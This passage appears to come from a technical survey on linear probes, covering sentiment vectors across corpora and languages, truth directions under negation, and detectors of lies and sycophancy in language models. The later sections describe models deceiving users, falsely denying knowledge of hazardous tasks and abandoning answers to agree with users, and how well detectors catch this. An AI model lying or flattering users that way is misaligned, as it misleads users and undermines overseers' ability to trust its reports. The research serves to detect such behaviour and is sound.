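Lyngbaek and colleagues made this comparison in 2026 with the three collections from their test of linearity. The Facebook status updates are in English, date from 2012 and 2013, and were each rated by two people. The researchers built a valence vector from each collection and used it to score all three. The table shows the Spearman correlations between these scores and the human ratings. The last column gives the result for XLM-RoBERTa, the classifier from the researchers' earlier study.

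| Collection scored | Fiction4 vector | EmoBank vector | Facebook vector | XLM-RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fiction4 | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| EmoBank | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| Facebook | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.74 |

Each collection's own vector gave the highest correlation, but only by 0.01 to 0.04. It was tested partly on sentences used to build it, which could have inflated its score. Lyngbaek and colleagues therefore also scored each fifth of a collection with a vector built from the other four fifths. The average correlations were 0.66 for Fiction4, 0.71 for EmoBank and 0.70 for Facebook, so reusing sentences had not inflated the results. Correlations for vectors from other collections were at most 0.05 below these averages.

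This is strong evidence that features peculiar to one collection, such as Andersen's characters or Facebook slang, contribute little to the scores, but weaker evidence that features shared by all three contribute little. For example, unhappy sentences may mention illness more often in every collection. A vector that partly measured illness would then transfer well and give wrong scores only on unusual texts, such as thank-you letters to a hospital.

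The results by genre are more uneven:

| Genre | Fiction4 vector | EmoBank vector | Facebook vector | XLM-RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hymns (Danish) | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| Fairy tales (Danish) | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Hemingway's prose | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Plath's poetry | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.57 |
| EmoBank fiction | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| Letters | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
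| Blogs | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.65 |
| Newspapers | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Essays | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| Travel guides | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.49 |

The Facebook vector lost the most on essays (0.08) and fairy tales (0.06). All three vectors and the classifier did poorly on travel guides, so the problem probably lies in the texts or their ratings.

The first two rows are also a test across languages, because EmoBank and the Facebook set contain only English. A vector from modern English status updates reached 0.62 on Danish hymns from 1798 to 1873, slightly above the classifier. This transfer depends largely on the multilingual embedding model, which has to place Danish and English sentences with similar meanings close together.

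The classifier's training data was tweets, which resemble status updates, and it beat the collection's own vector on Facebook by 0.74 to 0.68. Its lead might have been larger if Lyngbaek and colleagues hadn't converted every neutral label to 0. A specialised classifier is therefore the better choice for text close to its training data, while the vectors performed better on literature.

Lyngbaek and colleagues used a single embedding model and two related languages. Anyone using a different model would have to rebuild the vector, because coordinates in one model's space mean nothing in another's. We don't know whether sentiment would transfer equally well in another model or to a distant language. The unstable Yoruba vectors described earlier are a reason for caution, although they came from other models.

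### Arousal and dominance

Lyngbaek and colleagues also built vectors for arousal and dominance. On held-out sentences, arousal scores correlated with human ratings at 0.65 for Facebook but only 0.36 for EmoBank. The correlation for dominance, which only EmoBank includes, was 0.35.

Holding out sentences made more difference for arousal than for valence. The arousal correlation was 0.36 on held-out sentences, but 0.42 when the same EmoBank sentences were used to build and test the vector. We would expect this if the high- and low-arousal means are close together, because sampling error then makes up more of the vector.

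The low figures could mean that the embeddings represent arousal and dominance less linearly than valence, or that the ratings are noisy. Agreement between raters on arousal, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.82 on Facebook and 0.25 on EmoBank, which seems to support the second explanation.

Noise in the ratings lowers a correlation even if the scores are perfect. Suppose a rating is x = t + e, where t is the sentence's true arousal and e is an error unrelated to t or to the projection score. The error doesn't change the covariance between score and rating, but it does make the ratings more spread out. Since a correlation is the covariance divided by both standard deviations, it falls:

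observed correlation = true correlation × √reliability

Reliability is the share of the ratings' variance that comes from t. If reliability is 0.64, a true correlation of 0.50 appears as 0.40, an effect psychologists call attenuation.

Averaging k ratings raises the reliability from r, the reliability of a single rating, to kr/(1 + (k − 1)r). The last column of the table shows each correlation divided by the square root of this reliability, with alpha in place of r.

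| | Alpha | Ratings per sentence | Correlation with projection | Corrected for noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EmoBank valence | 0.34 | 10 | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| EmoBank arousal | 0.25 | 10 | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| EmoBank dominance | 0.22 | 10 | 0.35 | 0.41 |
| Facebook valence | 0.72 | 2 | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| Facebook arousal | 0.82 | 2 | 0.65 | 0.68 |

Noise in the ratings explains little of the difference. If the Facebook ratings had been as unreliable as EmoBank's averages, the correlation for arousal would have dropped from 0.65 to about 0.60, still far above the 0.36 for EmoBank. Noise could explain the whole difference only if each EmoBank sentence had a single rating. The correction is approximate, because it strictly applies only to Pearson correlations and assumes that raters don't share a bias.

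Weak linear encoding of arousal can't be the whole explanation either, because the same embedding model gave 0.65 on Facebook. The model might encode arousal well in status updates, where capital letters and exclamation marks signal excitement, but poorly in newspapers and essays.

Another possibility is that EmoBank's sentences differ less in arousal than the status updates do. Noise in the projection score matters more when the true differences are small. If the noise were the same in both collections, EmoBank's sentences would need to vary about half as widely as the status updates to produce the corrected figures of 0.41 and 0.68. A narrow range would also help explain the low alpha, because raters agree less when the differences are small. Testing this would require rating a sample from both collections on one scale, because their existing ratings use different scales.

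There is no second collection to compare for dominance. A dominance vector might also partly track valence, if people who feel in control usually feel good. Testing how well the valence vector predicts the dominance ratings would show how much the dominance vector adds.

### Truth and the word "not"

Truth is harder to score than sentiment because true and false statements can use almost the same words. Researchers usually want to find out from a language model's hidden states whether the model represents a statement as true.

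Marks and Tegmark built truth vectors from simple statements about cities, numbers and Spanish words, then tested them on other topics. The truth of a statement correlated with the probability LLaMA-2-70B assigned to its text, at 0.85 for cities and 0.95 for Spanish translations. A vector that tracked probable text instead of truth would therefore transfer between these two topics and look like a truth vector.

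Negated statements tend to be false when they are probable. After "The city of Paris is not in", the most probable country is France, which makes the statement false. The correlation between probability and truth was −0.63 for negated statements about cities and −0.89 for negated statements about translations. Marks and Tegmark also trained directions on text with no truth value that ended in either a likely or an unlikely word. Those directions classified translations well but did worse than chance on some of the collections where probable text tends to be false.

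Negation also changed the direction that separated true statements from false ones. In the early layers of LLaMA-2-13B, the direction from false to true for negated statements about cities was opposite to the direction for affirmative ones. The two directions were at right angles in later layers and aligned in still later ones.

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, in *Truth is Universal* (2024), explained such failures with two directions, a general truth direction g and another, p, that reverses when a statement is negated. The difference between true and false means is then g + p for affirmative statements and g − p for negated ones. If we project negated statements onto the affirmative vector, the gap between the true and false averages is proportional to

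(g + p)·(g − p) = ‖g‖² − ‖p‖²

The affirmative vector ranks negated statements correctly if g is longer than p, fails to separate them if the two are equally long, and ranks them in reverse if p is longer. Averaging the affirmative and negated differences leaves only g. This is the same fix as averaging over sentences with and without an exclamation mark.

Training on both affirmative and negated statements improved transfer in most of Marks and Tegmark's experiments, mainly to other negated statements. But the difference of means in the 70-billion-parameter model worked poorly when trained on the combined set of city statements, and they could not explain why.

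*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) followed the two directions through all 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B. It used logistic classifiers, but the results fit the formula well. At layer 7, the reversing direction explained about 38% of the variance related to truth and the general direction about 10%. A classifier trained on affirmative statements was almost perfect on them from layer 4, but its AUROC on negated statements was near 0 between layers 4 and 10. At layer 12, the two directions each explained about 33%. In the middle layers, the general direction became the stronger of the two, and the classifier transferred well to negated statements.

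In an earlier study, *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025), Bao, Zhang and colleagues trained four kinds of classifier, including a difference of means, on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on negated ones. They counted any AUROC above 0.5, the chance level, as successful transfer. By that measure, transfer failed on every topic in Llama 2 7B but succeeded on four in Llama 3.1 8B and all six in the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 70B. They conclude that more capable models represent truth more consistently. But they tested Llama 3.1 8B at layer 12, where Poulis and colleagues found the two directions equally strong, so transfer might have been better at a later layer.

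True and false may not be opposite ends of one line. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) found one direction that separates true statements from all others and another that separates false statements from all others. If truth ran along a single line, the cosine between these directions would be −1, but averaged over 16 models it was less negative, especially for the method that generalised best. This resembles the result for neutral sentiment. If true statements, false statements and statements that are neither had equally spaced means, the corresponding differences of means would have a cosine of −0.5.

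### Transfer to other kinds of truth and to lies

Transfer also depends on how a model has to work out whether a statement is true. Poulis and colleagues found that a classifier trained on simple facts about cities still worked when a statement combined two such facts, but largely failed on statements about how many cities in a list of five are in a given country. A classifier trained on the two-city version of this counting task reached an AUROC of only 0.57 on the five-city version, compared with 0.82 for one trained on the five-city version itself. The five-city statements may be harder partly because they are longer.

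The prompt also affects how well a truth direction transfers. When Poulis and colleagues put a question about correctness before each statement, the truth directions for simple facts became almost perpendicular to those found without the question, and transfer between the two formats dropped sharply at some layers. But the question helped classifiers trained on arithmetic recognise true facts about cities.

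*The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) reaches a more pessimistic conclusion. It compared logistic classifiers that predict whether answers are correct in several question-answering datasets. Most pairs of classifier directions had a cosine below 0.5, and classifiers transferred only between datasets whose directions were well aligned.

The failed transfers are better evidence than the cosines. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* reports cosines near zero for most pairs of datasets, including some that transfer almost perfectly. For example, a classifier trained on definitions reached 0.99 on empirical facts. Two directions can rank texts alike despite a low plain cosine if they differ mainly along dimensions in which the texts hardly vary.

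In that study, classifiers for Llama 3.3 70B transferred well among definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical truth. They scored only about 0.55 when the model abandoned its own answer to agree with a user. They did equally badly when the prompt asked the model to play a dishonest person, so that a true statement broke the user's expectation. But one classifier trained on all the datasets did well on each of them. Two datasets can therefore share a useful direction even when classifiers don't transfer between them, because a single dataset may be too narrow to isolate that direction.

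Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) reached a compatible conclusion in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, after training on more than 40 datasets. Adding different datasets improved transfer more than adding examples did. The formula for leaks predicts this for a difference of means. More examples from one source reduce only sampling error, but more sources can also average out the properties peculiar to each.

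Adding training data from a single source can make transfer worse, as it sometimes did for the lie detectors in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026). With 3,000 training examples, the detectors' AUROC on Llama 3.3 70B was 0.18 to 0.49 lower for a new kind of lie than for familiar ones. More access to the model's internals generally improved detection of new lies, though not of every kind. It also widened the performance gap between familiar and new lies. The paper suggests that hidden states contain more detail specific to each kind of lie, which a classifier can overfit.

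### Do differences of means transfer better than trained classifiers?

Difference-of-means vectors should plausibly transfer to a new corpus better than a classifier's direction, because a classifier adapts to how the source texts vary. That variation may change in the new corpus while the shift due to the concept stays the same.

In the earlier formality example, the Fisher discriminant raised the AUROC from 0.76 to 0.88 by subtracting part of the second coordinate. In a new corpus where the two coordinates are uncorrelated, the subtraction only adds noise, and the discriminant's AUROC falls to 0.71. If the correlation reverses to −0.8, the discriminant's AUROC falls to 0.66. The difference of means stays at 0.76 in both cases.

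But adapting a direction to the source corpus can also help it transfer. In the exclamation-mark example, the Fisher discriminant greatly reduced the leak, so a corpus with the opposite punctuation pattern would harm it much less than it would harm the difference of means. We can't tell from theory alone which method transfers better.

Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, compared difference of means with logistic regression in Llama 3.1 8B. For deception, they trained on hidden states from 306 facts, each with one prompt that called the model honest and another that called it deceptive. They then tested the directions on scenarios where the model had a reason to lie. With the last token alone, difference of means reached an AUROC of 0.696 and logistic regression reached 0.571. When they averaged over all tokens in the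 answer, logistic regression reached 0.722.

Which method did better also varied between test sets and behaviours. Logistic regression was better at detecting deception and high-stakes situations, while the difference of means was better at detecting sycophancy. Bajwa and Poesio standardised the hidden states only for logistic regression, which may have put the difference of means at a disadvantage.

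*Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) trained several detectors for Mistral Small 3.1 and tested them on four other kinds of lie at two layers. The difference of means had an average AUROC of 0.41 and logistic regression 0.47, both worse than chance. Most of the gap came from one test in which the model was told to deceive the user about itself.

On questions about hazardous tasks, where the model falsely denied knowing the answer, the difference of means scored only 0.14 at one layer and 0.19 at the other. Reversing its sign would have given 0.86 and 0.81, so the vector does separate these lies from honest answers, but with the opposite sign from the training data. A classifier trained and tested within each set averaged 0.93, although it used hidden states from after a follow-up question, so its score isn't strictly comparable.

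| Study | Test of transfer | Better method |
|---|---|---|
| Marks and Tegmark | Other topics and sentence forms | Logistic regression in the 7B model, about equal in the 13B and 70B models |
| Bao and colleagues | Affirmative to negated statements | About equal in the more capable models |
| *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* | Between five types of truth | Logistic regression |
| Bajwa and Poesio | New deception, high-stakes and sycophancy data | Logistic regression for two behaviours, difference of means for one |
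| Moustafa and colleagues | Four other kinds of lie | Logistic regression, but both below chance |

The comparison between five types of truth is slightly biased towards logistic regression, because the researchers used it to choose the layers before they tried the other methods. Bao and colleagues found that a support vector machine, another linear classifier, transferred best from plain statements to question answering.

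These results don't show that differences of means generally transfer better. Their advantage is clearest for sycophancy and for deception with the last token alone. In most other comparisons, the choice of method mattered less than the model, the layer and how closely the new texts resembled the old ones.
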